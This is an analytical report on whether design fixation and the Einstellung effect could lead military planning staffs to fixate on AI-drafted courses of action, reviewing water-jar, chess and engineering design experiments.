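# Design fixation and the Einstellung effect as precedents for fixation on AI-drafted military plans

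## How a staff plans, and what fixation on a draft would mean

Design fixation and the Einstellung effect are two ways an idea already in a person's mind can limit the search for other ideas. Psychologists and engineering researchers have studied them for decades, mostly with puzzles and small design problems. They are relevant to military planning because language models can now write a complete course of action, which is a plan for accomplishing a mission that sets out who does what, when, where and why. A staff, the officers who prepare plans for a commander, may therefore read a finished plan before they have thought of one themselves.

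Suppose a division receives an order to cross a river and seize a town on the far bank. An operations officer feeds the order, a map and a list of units into a planning tool. Within minutes the staff has a titled plan, in which two brigades cross at the northern bridges while artillery suppresses the defenders and a third brigade waits to exploit any success. The intelligence officer has not yet worked out where the enemy's guns are, and the engineers have not looked at the river banks. The staff still has about two days to plan, and the draft may shape all of that work.

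### The planning process and its tests

US Army staffs plan using the military decision-making process. Kuczynski (2023), in *Military Decision-Making Process*, describes it as a systematic way for commanders and staffs to apply critical and creative thinking, together with doctrine, to a problem. It is still the primary planning process for division staffs, according to the U.S. Army's *Staff Processes in LSCO Part III* (2026), a paper on planning in large-scale combat operations. The Army authorizes nine people for a division's plans cell, including specialists in maneuver, intelligence, fires and sustainment. A properly manned cell can complete the process in about two days, by the paper's estimate.

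The process has seven steps, which already stood in this order in the U.S. Army's *Staff Organization and Operations*, a manual of 1997 that the Army has since rescinded:

1. Receipt of mission. The order arrives from the higher headquarters, the commander gives initial guidance, and the staff divides up the available time.
2. Mission analysis. The staff works out what the order demands and what stands in the way.
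3. Course-of-action development. The staff drafts one or more schemes, each at first little more than a one-page sketch.
4. Course-of-action analysis. The staff wargames each scheme against the expected enemy and records the result in a synchronization matrix, a table of which unit acts when and what must happen first.
5. Course-of-action comparison. The staff weighs the schemes against common criteria.
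6. Course-of-action approval. The commander decides.
7. Orders production. The staff turns the approved scheme into an order for subordinate units.

Most of a staff's own ideas come out of mission analysis. Pitts (2025), who teaches tactics at the Army's staff college, illustrates this in *Planning* with a river crossing. An immature staff copies "conduct river crossing" into its list of tasks and moves on, while a mature staff asks where the river is narrow enough to bridge, whether the approaches will bear traffic, where a crossing is impossible, and whether the crossing comes early in the advance or deep into it. The answers largely determine which schemes are worth drawing. Pitts cites the 2022 edition of the Army's planning manual, which suggests spending 30 percent of the time on mission analysis and 20 percent on course-of-action development. If the staff has 48 hours, that is about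 14 hours and 10 hours.

A course of action must then pass five tests. Brender's *Risk-Decision Methodology* (2025) and Pitts (2025), both written for Army planners, list the same five.

- Suitable: it does what the mission needs. An older Army formulation, which the U.S. Army's *Developing multiple sustainment courses of action in support of a maneuver plan* takes from a previous manual, adds that it must stay within the commander's intent and planning guidance.
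- Feasible: the unit can carry it out with the time, space and resources that it has or can get.
- Acceptable: the likely advantage justifies the cost and the risk.
- Distinguishable: it differs in substance from the other courses of action.
- Complete: it addresses all the tasks, in the short gloss of the Marine Corps Association's *The Marine Corps Planning Process*, a summary of a sister service's method.

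Only distinguishability concerns the range of plans. A staff can apply the other four tests to a single course of action, and Pitts notes that distinguishability matters only if the staff builds more than one. So one excellent draft could pass every test that applies to it even if the staff considered no other plan.

Staffs can settle on one plan without seriously considering others even when no computer is involved. Brender, who has taught the process, finds that they habitually develop the one scheme the commander has directed and add two "throwaways" to make up the number. The U.S. Army paper on division planning records that plans cells in exercises tend to go straight from course-of-action development to targeting without wargaming. It also recommends handing a plan over to a different cell, because newcomers notice refinements that the original planners miss "after days of admiring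 the same problem." These are observations by instructors and exercise observers rather than measurements. Even so, a staff with an AI draft should be compared with staffs as they actually work, and they may not search very widely for alternatives.

### Where an AI draft enters

In the opening case, the draft arrives between receipt of mission and mission analysis, although a staff normally produces this kind of draft later, during course-of-action development. Throughout this report, "AI draft" means a complete course of action that a language model has written and that the staff sees before developing its own.

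An early public example is COA-GPT, a system from the Army Research Laboratory. Goecks and Waytowich (2024) gave a GPT-4 model extracts from doctrine, including six forms of maneuver such as envelopment and frontal attack, along with the mission, the terrain and the position of every known unit. The system returned several courses of action within seconds, each with a name, a purpose and a sketch. Producing a final version that incorporated a person's comments took a few minutes.

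The test mission resembled the opening case. In a modified version of the video game StarCraft II, a force of 16 units had to cross a river with four bridges and seize an objective in the far corner of the map. In one sample plan, the force secured bridgeheads at several places and then massed for the final attack. The human input was two fixed instructions. One sent both aviation units against the enemy's aviation. The other assigned a single bridge to the scouts and split the remaining ground force into two groups, each heading for enemy artillery. Goecks and Waytowich standardized these comments to keep the comparison fair, so they don't show how real officers would respond. The workflow is still suggestive, because a person selects and amends a machine's plan without ever having to produce a rival plan.

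Outsiders cannot easily tell how many headquarters now work this way. Park, Shim and Kim (2026), in *Architecture of an AI-Based Automated Course of Action Generation System*, report that many nations and defense companies are developing such systems but that public technical details and evaluations remain limited. They propose a system but do not test it. Their design would also use a language model in mission analysis, so a staff would have done even less of its own thinking by the time it saw a finished plan.

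### Fixation and its neighbors

The Einstellung effect (from the German for, roughly, "mental set") occurs when a familiar method or idea comes to mind first and keeps a person from finding a better one. In the best-known experiments, people who have practiced one method of measuring out water keep using it when a simpler one would do. Pitts describes something similar among planners. A unit that has trained six times in the open desert of the National Training Center in California will plan a long-range desert fight for its seventh exercise, even though that exercise is in the hills and one-vehicle-wide corridors of Hohenfels, Germany. He does not use the psychological term, and ignorance of the German terrain might explain the mistake equally well.

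Design fixation is unintended adherence to known or displayed ideas, which limits the designs a person produces. The problems usually have no single best answer, and the idea may come from an example the person saw a few minutes earlier. In the river case, the draft crosses at the bridges. The staff then sketches three alternatives that all cross at the bridges too, although the division has pontoon equipment and there is a quiet stretch of bank to the south. If the staff had considered the pontoons and rejected them because the enemy's artillery covers that bank, its preference for the bridges would be deliberate, and therefore a judgment rather than fixation.

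An AI draft is more like the example in a design fixation study than the practiced method in an Einstellung study, since the staff sees the draft but has not practiced it. Regular use could blur the difference, because a staff that has worked through thirty drafts built from the same handful of maneuvers has also practiced one method a good deal.

Anchoring, the pull of a first value or proposal on a later judgment, is easy to confuse with fixation. Suppose the draft allots 90 minutes to the crossing. An engineer who would have estimated four hours on his own settles on two and a half after seeing the draft. This error distorts an estimate without removing any option, so it can occur even in a staff that is weighing five quite different plans.

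Automation bias is accepting a machine's output without enough checking, or missing what the machine does not flag. For example, a draft might route tanks over a bridge too weak to carry them, and nobody looks up the load limit. Better checking would catch this error but would not necessarily help with fixation. A staff can verify every line of the draft, find the weak bridge, move the tanks to a stronger one and still never think of crossing on pontoons.

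In a real headquarters the four effects would probably occur together. Some of the evidence comes from experiments that record only how often people agreed with a computer, which is not enough to distinguish the effects.

### Copying, narrowing and harm

Reading a draft early might affect a staff in three ways. The staff might copy features of the draft, so that they appear in its own plan more often than they otherwise would. It might narrow its search and consider fewer kinds of plan, where three versions of a bridge crossing count as one kind. It might also be harmed, meaning that its final plan is worse than the one it would have produced without the draft. Harm is the hardest of the three to establish because it requires both a comparison group and a defensible way of scoring plans.

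Copying and narrowing do not necessarily make a plan worse. Suppose plans could be scored out of 100. Without a draft, a staff considers a bridge crossing worth 60, a pontoon crossing worth 70 and an air assault worth 50, and it picks the pontoon crossing. If the staff instead starts with a draft worth 80 and adopts it without considering anything else, its plan is ten points better, despite total copying and severe narrowing. With a draft worth 60, the same behavior makes the plan ten points worse. In this simple picture, narrowing does harm only when the staff would otherwise have found a better plan and recognized it as better. How often that happens depends on the quality of the draft, how well the staff searches unaided, and how well it judges what it finds.

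Many of the failures that Pitts recounts came from missing detail in an otherwise sound scheme. In one exercise, an airborne battalion planned to send four companies down the same route at night, and nobody had settled the order of march until a company commander asked about it at the end of the rehearsal. If a borrowed scheme frees several hours for such questions, the staff may do better with one well-developed plan than with three that lack detail.

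There is also evidence on the other side. Another of Pitts's battalions wrote its order for seizing an airfield weeks in advance, so it had enough time, but the plan was little more than a route from the drop zones and a circle around the objective. After fighting the battle, the same officers drew a much better plan in 15 minutes. They knew more by then, so the comparison favors the second plan, but it still suggests that a trained staff can miss a better plan that it could have found.

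Narrowing may also do harm that a study would miss if it scored only the chosen plan against the expected enemy. Brender defends preparing three genuine courses of action because the two that are not chosen remain useful as branch plans, ready if circumstances change, and as deception plans, which are believable because they could have worked. If all of a staff's alternatives depend on the same bridges and the enemy destroys those bridges, the staff has no workable alternative, even if its chosen plan scored well.

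The question is how much a staff copies from an AI draft it sees before developing its own course of action, how far the draft narrows the range of plans it considers, and whether the final plan is worse as a result. The cleanest test would be to give comparable staffs the same mission, show a random half of them a draft at the start, count the kinds of plan each staff considered, and have judges score the final plans without knowing which staffs had seen the draft.

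Other evidence addresses parts of that question. In puzzle experiments the researcher knows the better answer, so harm is easy to see, but the tasks are very different from planning a division's river crossing. Studies that show designers an example solution are good for measuring copying and variety, but less so for measuring whether the finished design is any worse. Experiments in which a computer proposed a flight plan to pilots and dispatchers come closer, because the participants were professionals judging a machine's proposal in their own line of work. Recent studies of generative AI involve the relevant technology, and military trials of language models involve the relevant task. However, a trial that scores only the machine's plan doesn't show how reading it affects the officers who must improve or replace it.

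## Experiments in which a familiar method hides a better one

The best-known experiments on the Einstellung effect use the water-jar problems that Abraham Luchins, a student of the Gestalt psychologist Max Wertheimer, published in a 1942 monograph. The idea came from earlier experiments in Berlin. Shulman (1951), in the McGill University thesis *On Some Factors Influencing Mechanization in Problem Solving*, recounts that the psychologists Zener and Duncker ran these experiments between 1925 and 1930 but did not publish them. They found that people who had become used to solving problems one way usually overlooked an obvious, simple solution to the next problem.

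### Luchins's water jars

The solver has three unmarked jars and unlimited water. In the first practice problem, jars A, B and C hold 21, 127 and 3 units, and he must measure out exactly 100. He fills B, then fills A from it, leaving 106 units in B. He then fills C from B twice, leaving 100. The formula is B − A − 2C.

Four more practice problems use the same formula with different numbers. For instance, jars of 14, 163 and 25 units yield 99. Both the practiced method and a simpler one solve the two critical problems that come next. In one, the jars hold 23, 49 and 3 units and the target is 20. The practiced method works, since 49 − 23 − 6 = 20, but the solver could also fill the 23-unit jar and pour off 3 (A − C).

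The extinction problem comes next, and on it the practiced method fails while a simpler one works. The jars hold 28, 76 and 3 units, and the target is 25. B − A − 2C gives 42, but A − C gives 25. Two more critical problems close the series. *同一問題による同一大学・同一学部学生の15年間の変化* (2006), a Tohoku University study that used a revised version of the task, reprints Luchins's whole list and points out a small flaw in it. The first practice problem has a second solution, since 127 − (9 × 3) is also 100.

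Most people who have worked through the practice problems miss the shortcut. In one group of college freshmen, according to Shulman, 77 percent of the solutions to the first two critical problems used the long method. Bilalić, McLeod and Gobet (2008), in *Inflexibility of experts*, report that over 80 percent of people missed the shortcut. Citing a 1959 monograph by Abraham and Edith Luchins, they also report that 64 percent of the trained participants failed the extinction problem, against 5 percent of a control group that had skipped the practice problems and started with the critical ones. The percentages vary between accounts, probably because Luchins tested thousands of people of all ages and levels of schooling and each account picks a different group, but every account shows a large difference between trained and untrained people.

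A critical problem tests whether habit narrows the options a person considers, and an extinction problem tests whether that narrowing does harm. Someone who uses the long method on a critical problem overlooks a shorter one and does some extra pouring, but he still gets exactly 20 units of water. On the extinction problem, the same habit leaves him without an answer.

Shulman objected that a person who has learned the long method can solve a critical problem in a few seconds, so looking for a shortcut would probably take longer than the shortcut saves. Some of what looks like blindness could therefore be a sensible decision not to search. This explanation does not work for the extinction problem, which people could solve only by looking for another method.

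### How much practice it takes

Luchins maintained that the number of practice problems made no difference after the first. In *Increased Practice with "Set" Problems Hinders Performance on the Water Jar Task*, Crooks and McNeil (2009) noted that he had never offered systematic evidence for this claim and tested it. They randomly assigned 81 undergraduates who had never heard of the water jar task to solve 0, 1, 5, 10, 20 or 40 practice problems. All then worked through two critical problems, the extinction problem and two more critical problems, with instructions to go as fast as they could while staying accurate.

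| Practice problems | Used the shortcut on both of the first two critical problems | Solved the extinction problem |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 76% | 95% |
| 1 | 22% | 89% |
| 5 | 27% | 100% |
| 10 | 0% | 100% |
| 20 | 12% | 75% |
| 40 | 7% | 43% |

A single practice problem cut use of the shortcut from 76 percent to 22 percent. The percentages and test statistics that Crooks and McNeil report imply that 16 of 21 people used the shortcut without practice and two of nine used it after one problem. A gap that wide is unlikely to be chance, but the groups are too small to estimate its size precisely.

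In the last column, eight of the nine people with one practice problem solved the extinction problem, as did everyone with five or ten. The share who solved it slipped at 20 and fell below half only at 40. So people began overlooking the alternative after a single practice problem, but it took dozens before most of them couldn't find it when the old method failed.

This fits badly with the older figure of 64 percent failing after only five practice problems. The difference may come from the participants, since Luchins tested schoolchildren as well as adults, and Crooks and McNeil tested university students aged 18 to 22. Whatever the reason, the more alarming of the two classic results seems less dependable. Fatigue could also be a confound, because forty practice problems take longer than none. Crooks and McNeil doubt that it matters much, since the extra time never exceeded half an hour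 and people solved their fortieth problem faster than their first.

Seeing the long method fail on the extinction problem helped students switch to the shortcut. Crooks and McNeil found that 24 of the 81 students used the shortcut on both critical problems before the extinction problem, and 44 used it on both afterwards. The other 37 went back to the long method at least once (or, rarely, made a mistake), although most of them had just used the short one successfully.

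The Tohoku University data show the same pattern in somewhat larger groups. In 1988, 27 of 39 science students used the simple method on both test problems when they had no practice, compared with 21 of 49 after two practice problems and 9 of 41 after four. Students from the same faculty were much less flexible in 2003, when the corresponding numbers were 13 of 30, 2 of 31 and 1 of 31. The results without practice show that many people miss the shortcut unaided, so practice can only hide it from those who would otherwise have found it.

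One exposure seems to be enough to cause narrowing, at least on these puzzles. However, "one exposure" here means that a person worked out a method for himself and used it to reach a correct answer. That involves much more than reading someone else's solution, and the water-jar experiments do not show what reading alone would do.

### Warnings, pressure and real water

Luchins tried to counter the effect by warning people, "Don't be blind." More than half of those warned then found the simple solution, according to Futility Closet's *The Einstellung Effect* (2022), a short popular account. Crooks and McNeil likewise report that the warning made students less likely to rely on the practiced method. The warning is easy to give and apparently useful, but if "more than half" is right, a sizable minority still missed the simple solution.

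In the opening of a 1950 paper, which Psychology Software Tools reproduces next to a computer version of the task, Luchins and Edith Luchins describe their attempts to prevent or weaken the Einstellung effect as on the whole "quite ineffective."

Time pressure makes people more likely to stick with a familiar method. Shulman reports that people in Luchins's experiments relied more on the long method when hurried, even though the short one would have saved time. In 1950, the psychologist Rokeach varied how long people had between seeing a problem and writing an answer, and the groups with the least time gave the most rigid answers. Shulman does not give the size of these effects.

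Several doctoral students of that period studied stress instead, usually inducing it by insulting participants' abilities or giving them an unsolvable problem. Their results are less uniform. In Robert Harris's experiment, stressed people took longer to solve the extinction problem but were no more likely than others to use the long method on the critical one. Christie, who used frustration, found more attempts to force the long method onto the extinction problem. These two studies suggest that pressure mainly makes it harder for people to drop a habit that no longer works. But Sydney Pally concluded that a threat to self-esteem made people more rigid on a set of measures that included the critical problems.

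Another possibility is that the effect depends partly on working with pencil and paper. In the usual procedure, the "jars" are three numbers on a sheet. *Einstellung defused* (Vallée-Tourangeau, Euden and Hearn, 2011) reports two experiments in which some participants solved the problems on paper and others used actual jars at a sink. The people at the sink persisted with the long method significantly less. *Diagrams, Jars, and Matchsticks* (Vallée-Tourangeau and Vallée-Tourangeau, 2014) describes the procedure in more detail. Participants at the sink had no pen or paper and had to find each amount by pouring. They learned the long sequence without trouble during practice, but on the test problems they were more likely than the paper group to switch to simpler pourings and to solve the extinction problem.

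Vallée-Tourangeau and Vallée-Tourangeau think that handling the jars lets people see what the jars can do, so they rely less on a remembered formula. A more mundane explanation is that people may look harder for a shortcut when it saves them real work. The long method takes an extra subtraction or two on paper, but at a sink it takes several trips with a heavy jar. That would be the converse of Shulman's complaint. Both explanations could be true, and the experiments do not distinguish between them.

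Abraham and Edith Luchins had tried real jars in 1950, with little success. According to Shulman, they blamed their participants' existing attitudes toward arithmetic. Removing the pen and paper may have made the difference sixty years later, though nobody seems to have compared the two setups directly. The safest reading is that working with the actual materials can weaken the effect but does not reliably do so.

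### Chess positions with two ways to win

Ten minutes of measuring water does not make someone an expert, so psychologists turned to chess to learn whether the effect matters for skilled people in their own field. Chess players already have years of practice, so the experiments need no training phase.

Pertti Saariluoma published the first such experiments in 1990, and Bilalić and colleagues summarize them. In one, six players saw chess positions with a familiar good solution and a less familiar better one. They chose the familiar solution 67 percent of the time and the better one 11 percent of the time. A matched group of six saw the same positions with one piece moved so that the familiar solution no longer worked, and they found the better solution 69 percent of the time. Since the better solution was the same in both versions, the familiar one must have kept players from finding it. But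 Saariluoma's players were fairly weak, and in a companion experiment he told players to find a checkmate as fast as possible, which discourages looking for a second one.

Bilalić and colleagues removed both limitations. In their first experiment, 34 strong players from clubs and tournaments in England and Bosnia had unlimited time to find the shortest win. The position contained a five-move win by "smothered mate," a sequence that every young player learns. White sacrifices the queen to lure an enemy piece onto the king's escape square, then gives checkmate with a knight. The position also contained a less familiar win in three moves, in which the queen stays safe and gives checkmate from a square beside the king. Both lines begin with the same check, so a player had to look one move ahead to see the difference.

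For comparison, the researchers used the chess equivalent of an extinction problem. They moved only one black bishop from the first position, to a square where it prevented the smothered mate, leaving the three-move win as the only solution.

Chess ratings average about 1500, with a standard deviation of 200 points. The weakest of the 34 players, called Candidate Masters, had ratings of about 2100, three standard deviations above the average. The strongest were Grand Masters with ratings above 2500. In the position with both wins, all six Grand Masters found the shorter one. Three of the six International Masters did, along with two of the 11 Masters and none of the 11 Candidate Masters. Everyone who had missed it then found it in the comparison position.

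Bilalić and colleagues also gave the comparison position to 24 weaker players who had never seen the position with two solutions. This let them express the damage in terms of skill, by finding how weak an undistracted player has to be to do as badly as a distracted expert. A second experiment used the same method with new experts, four different tactical positions and the more natural instruction to find the best move within five minutes.

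| Experts, with the familiar solution present | First experiment | Second experiment | Weaker players, without it | First experiment | Second experiment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| International Masters | 50% | 92% (includes Grand Masters) | Class A | 63% | 91% |
| Masters | 18% | 69% | Class B | 13% | 66% |
| Candidate Masters | 0% | 35% | Class C | 0% | 47% |

In every row, the experts do only about as well as players rated about 600 points, or three standard deviations, below them. A gap that large normally leaves an average player with almost no chance of beating a Candidate Master.

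The figure of three standard deviations needs some caution, however, because in the first experiment it depends on very few people. Fifty percent of the International Masters is three players, and 13 percent of Class B is one. In the last row of that experiment both percentages are zero, which would also be consistent with a much larger loss. The second experiment supports roughly the same figure and is better evidence, since it averages over four positions and most of its percentages are well away from zero.

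The experts saw the comparison position after studying a nearly identical one, which may have helped them. Saariluoma still found the effect using two groups with no such overlap.

Strong chess players underestimate how often a familiar solution hides a better one. Bilalić and colleagues showed both solutions to 12 other experts and asked how many players at each level would find the shorter win in the first experiment. The experts estimated 86 percent of International Masters, 74 percent of Masters and 59 percent of Candidate Masters, but the actual figures were 50, 18 and 0 percent. One expert told the researchers, "You will have to find a harder problem than this." The better solution seems too obvious to miss once a person has seen it, so people who review a finished decision are likely to underestimate the effect of fixation.

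### What protects the strongest players

The players talked aloud while they worked, and the recordings show that all of them looked for a shorter win after spotting the smothered mate. Those who found it had searched for a median of 7 to 10 seconds, compared with 8 or 9 for those who failed. Bilalić and colleagues conclude that the strongest players succeeded because they knew more, and that motivation played no part. The shorter win was less common and therefore harder to recall, but a Grand Master had seen it often enough to retrieve it in those few seconds.

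The study's figures leave open the possibility that players missed the three-move win partly because they stopped searching too early, as people tend to do when they already have an answer that works. When the smothered mate was impossible, Candidate Masters took 120 seconds on average to find the three-move win, and Masters took 44. When the smothered mate was available, they gave up after about 8 seconds. A player who needs two minutes to find a move is unlikely to find it in 8 seconds, even without a familiar solution to distract him. Successful and unsuccessful players searched for equally long, but this does not rule out early stopping, because the less skilled players may have needed more time.

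In the second experiment, stronger players were more likely to see the best move immediately, and more likely to find it by searching when they did not. Grand Masters and International Masters saw it before they noticed the supposedly more familiar move in half of all cases, Masters in 25 percent and Candidate Masters in 9 percent. When players did not see it at once, the top group found it by searching in 11 of 12 cases on the three positions that allow the comparison, Masters in 13 of 24 and Candidate Masters in 11 of 32.

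Difficulty also mattered. A fifth position was easy, and every expert down to the Candidate Masters solved it despite the familiar alternative, though the alternative misled some of the average players. The clearest example of harm in the chess experiments came from one of the four harder positions, where the familiar move lost the game by force rather than merely missing a shortcut. A quarter of the Grand Masters failed to find the right move there, and only 13 percent of the Candidate Masters found it.

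A third experiment dealt with plans rather than combinations, which makes it the closest of the three to military planning. Twelve specialists in a particular chess opening first saw a position in which a standard pawn advance was right, then one in which a bishop stood elsewhere and the advance was wrong. All 12 judged both correctly. In a third position, the bishop stood where it had in the second, but a knight had also moved, which made the advance good again. Only four of the 12 found it, all of them Grand Masters. Most of the others mentioned the advance but dismissed it, as they had rightly done a few minutes earlier, even though the reason for rejecting it no longer applied.

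Fixation on rejecting a plan differs from the smothered-mate case because the players did think of the better plan. Counting the options they mentioned would not have revealed the error, which lay in how they evaluated that plan. The best players overcame the error because they were dissatisfied with their other plans and reexamined the one they had rejected.

Bilalić and colleagues conclude that inflexibility among experts is both real and a myth, and that more expertise cures it. Their data support this within chess, for players who were all far above average. Sheridan and Reingold (2013), in *The Mechanisms and Boundary Conditions of the Einstellung Effect in Chess*, compared experts with unrated club players and found that expertise gave less protection. In a position where the familiar move was good but not best, eight of the 17 experts and eight of the 17 club players chose it. These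 experts had an average rating of 2223, about the level of a Master or Candidate Master in the earlier experiments. Across both sets of results, only players at the very top reliably resisted the familiar move.

### Where players look while they search

Bilalić, McLeod and Gobet (2008), in *Why good thoughts block better ones*, recorded players' eye movements as they worked on the position with the smothered mate. They wanted to find out why a player who says he is searching for another solution fails to find an easy one. He might look at the right part of the board and not recognize what he sees, or he might not look there at all.

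The position's familiar features brought the smothered mate to the player's mind. Because the task was to find the fastest win, he then looked for something quicker, and said he was doing so. But his eyes kept returning to the squares that mattered for the smothered mate. He paid less attention to the squares that mattered for the three-move win, so he took in little that could have suggested it. He thought he had looked elsewhere, and since he had found nothing quicker, he concluded that no faster win existed. Two of the researchers, Bilalic and McLeod (2014), recall that players took 37 seconds on average to reach this point, and that every one of them named the smothered mate as the fastest win.

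Sheridan and Reingold note in their summary of the study that a separate control group saw the version without the smothered mate and found the three-move win. This answers the concern about the head start. When Bilalic and McLeod told players that the same short win had been available in the earlier position, one player said, "No, it is impossible," and thought they must have shown him a different problem.

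*The mechanism of the einstellung (set) effect*, a later review by Bilalić, McLeod and Gobet (2010), describes the process as a bias in attention. A person's first idea directs their attention toward information that fits it and away from information that does not. This continues without their awareness while they believe they are looking for alternatives. The bias is useful in ordinary situations, because an experienced person's first idea is usually sound and worth developing quickly.

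If this is right, it also explains why telling people to search harder has limited effect. The chess players had essentially received a stronger version of "Don't be blind." The researchers had told them to find the shortest win, and they tried, but most failed to find it. The explanation also qualifies the suspicion that they merely stopped too early. Thirty-seven seconds is longer than the brief looks in the earlier experiment, but extra time helps less when a person spends it on the same few squares. Both problems may be present, though, and a player who searched for five minutes might eventually have looked elsewhere.

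Sheridan and Reingold tested the idea further with 17 experts and 17 novices. They composed four positions in which one corner of the board seemed to offer a familiar checkmate that did not quite work, and the best move was elsewhere. The familiar move was still good in one position but a blunder in the other three. They mixed in eight ordinary positions to disguise the purpose, and gave players three minutes for each position.

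Everyone looked at the corner almost immediately, the experts after 0.4 seconds on average and the novices after 0.7. In the position where the familiar move was good, the players who chose it, experts and novices alike, kept looking at that corner from the first quarter of their thinking time to the last. The nine experts who chose a better move gradually looked away. In the three positions where the familiar move was a blunder, no expert and few novices chose it, and both groups gradually looked elsewhere.

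These results support the attention account, but the eye movements have another possible explanation. A player who has already chosen a move will keep looking at it to check that it works, so his gaze may result from his choice rather than cause it. The players in the 2008 study said they were looking for something else, which counts against this explanation, but people are not always accurate about their own thinking. The stronger evidence is that players found the better solution when the familiar one was removed, a result that does not depend on eye movements.

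The contrast between good moves and blunders is also limited evidence, because it compares a single position with three others and the positions differed in more ways than one. It seems to conflict with the position in Bilalić and colleagues' second experiment where the familiar move lost by force and most Candidate Masters still missed the right one. The most likely explanation for both results is that people drop a bad first idea when they can see that it is bad. An expert who refutes a blunder in a few seconds looks for another move, but a blunder with a deeper flaw holds his attention just as a sound move would. A decent idea is therefore more likely than an obviously poor one to keep people from finding something better.

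A familiar item can attract attention without any preceding practice in anagrams as well as in chess. In *The Einstellung effect in anagram problem solving*, Ellis and Reingold (2014) gave people six letters, one of them a decoy, and asked for a five-letter word. The three middle letters all belonged in the answer. When they spelled a familiar short word, people did worse than when the same three letters were in a meaningless order. Nobody had trained on the short word or proposed it as a solution.

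### A practiced routine and a first idea

These experiments usually share one name, but they involve two mechanisms that behave differently. The first is a practiced routine, in which people repeat a method until they apply it without examining the problem, and each repetition strengthens the habit. In the water-jar experiments, people become less flexible as the number of practice problems rises from one to forty. With enough practice, they try the routine even on the extinction problem, where it doesn't work, and then get stuck.

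In the other mechanism, a first idea steers attention. This requires no repetition during the task, only that the idea come to mind early and look good enough to pursue. The effect also seems easier to overcome. Chess experts who had missed the three-move win all found it once the smothered mate was no longer possible, whereas many of Luchins's participants could not solve the extinction problem at all. Bilalić and colleagues acknowledge this difference and add that it would have been surprising if such strong players could not find a checkmate in three moves.

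The two effects overlap. After five rounds of B − A − 2C, the long method is both a habit and the first idea that comes to mind, so both may hinder a water-jar solver. Most of the people who had solved only one practice problem missed the shortcut on the next, though nearly all of them found it when they needed it. One repetition is hardly enough to form a habit, so the first idea seems the more likely obstacle in their case.

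A single AI draft could set off only the second mechanism, since reading one draft is not practice. But the draft does give the officer an idea before he has formed any of his own. If that idea is competent and has no flaw he can spot quickly, it is the kind that held the chess players' attention.

Applying these findings to AI drafts is still an inference, because the first idea in these experiments came from the participants themselves. The chess player remembered the smothered mate from childhood, and the water-jar solver had worked out a method and used it successfully. An AI draft comes from outside. An officer might trust it less than his own idea and drop it sooner, or he might find it harder to put aside because it is written out in full and does not fade as a passing thought would. The experiments cannot settle which is more likely, because nobody gave the participants a finished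 answer before they began.

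## Experiments in which an example design narrows later designs

Engineering researchers have tested what happens when people see someone else's finished answer before they start, which the chess and water-jar studies did not test. Jansson and Smith did this first, in their 1991 paper *Design fixation*.

### Jansson and Smith's three student experiments

*Methodological diversity and theoretical integration* (Crilly, 2019) counts four experiments by Jansson and Smith, three with students and a fourth with professional designers. In the student experiments, everyone received the same written brief, and one group also received a drawing of an existing solution with deliberate flaws that contradicted the brief. *Design Fixation* (Condoor and LaVoie, 2007) adds that the students were in the final part of their degrees and had to produce as many solutions as they could. The experimenters passed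 the drawing off as a sample of the format they wanted. They then counted how often features of the example appeared in each group's sketches.

One problem asked students to design a car-mounted bicycle rack. According to *Car-Mounted Bicycle Rack*, an entry in an online catalog of design problems, the rack and the bicycle had to be easy to mount, and the rack had to fit all bicycles and cars without harming them. Students who saw an example design drew its features, including some that did not meet the requirements, more often than students who had only the brief.

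Another problem was to design a measuring cup that a blind person could use in cooking. Again, the example had features that were wrong for the stated problem, and the students who saw it reproduced those features more often than the control group did.

The third problem was to design an inexpensive, disposable, spill-proof coffee cup for one-handed use. The brief ruled out straws and mouthpieces. Crilly reports that participants kept repeating features of an example even when the researchers had told them to avoid those features.

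Neither Crilly nor Condoor and LaVoie give the size of these differences, only their direction. The direction is informative because the comparison with the control group accounts for students who would have drawn the same features without seeing an example.

Jansson and Smith took the repetition to be unconscious, because a designer has no reason to draw something the brief forbids. However, the experimenters had presented the drawing as a model of a proper answer. A student might have concluded that its features were acceptable, whatever the brief said. An officer could make the same mistake with a draft from an official planning tool.

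The 1991 experiments are good evidence of copying. They are also evidence of harm in a limited sense, because a sketch that breaks the brief is a worse sketch. In a real project, though, someone could catch a forbidden straw in a later review. The evidence for narrowing is weaker. Perttula and Liikkanen (2006), in *Exposure Effects in Design Idea Generation*, point out that researchers in this tradition usually counted how many designs people produced, not how many kinds. They expect a count of kinds would have shown a difference, but that is a guess. They also note that participants typically produced only three or four ideas, so the experiments cover just the start of a search.

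### How researchers score fixation

An invented case shows what the scores mean. Two designers, Ann and Ben, each draw five bicycle racks for a car. Ann has seen an example rack that sits on the roof, holds the wheels in rails and stays on with straps. Ben has seen only the brief.

| Sketch | Where the rack sits | What holds the bicycle | What holds the rack | Features shared with the example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
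| Ann 1 | Roof | Rails | Straps | 3 |
| Ann 2 | Roof | Rails | Bolts | 2 |
| Ann 3 | Roof | Clamp | Straps | 2 |
| Ann 4 | Roof | Rails | Magnets | 2 |
| Ann 5 | Tow bar | Clamp | Bolts | 0 |
| Ben 1 | Roof | Rails | Bolts | 2 |
| Ben 2 | Rear door | Hooks | Straps | 1 |
| Ben 3 | Tow bar | Clamp | Bolts | 0 |
| Ben 4 | Tow bar | Hooks | Bolts | 0 |
| Ben 5 | Inside the car | Clamp | Bolts | 0 |

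Ann's sketches contain nine of 15 possible shared features, or 60 percent, and Ben's contain three, or 20 percent. Ben never saw the example, so his 20 percent measures how often people think of these features without it. The difference, 40 percentage points, is the estimate of copying. If the straps scratch the paint, they also break the rule against harming the car, and a researcher could count them separately. Two of Ann's sketches have straps, and one of Ben's does.

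Variety is how many different kinds of solution a person produces. Ann and Ben each drew five sketches, but if the researcher sorts the racks by position, Ann has two kinds and Ben has four.

Novelty is how rare a solution is among all those produced for the problem. Five of the ten sketches put the rack on the roof, three on the tow bar, one on the rear door and one inside the car. One simple way to score a sketch is by the share of the ten that put the rack somewhere else, which gives 0.5 for the roof, 0.7 for the tow bar and 0.9 for the other two. Ann's sketches average 0.54 and Ben's average 0.74.

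The measured variety depends on how the researcher sorts the sketches. If they are sorted by what holds the bicycle, Ann has two kinds and Ben has three, so the gap shrinks from two kinds to one. Perttula and Liikkanen address this by dividing a device into its main functions and counting the different solutions to each. Other researchers ask a panel of experts to rate novelty, feasibility and relevance. Neroni, Vasconcelos and Crilly, in *Computer-based 'mental set' tasks*, complain that panels interpret these terms differently, which makes studies hard to compare. They add that in an open-ended problem it is hard to tell whether a designer overlooked an option or deliberately avoided it. Ben, for example, may have thought of magnets and decided that they would fall off.

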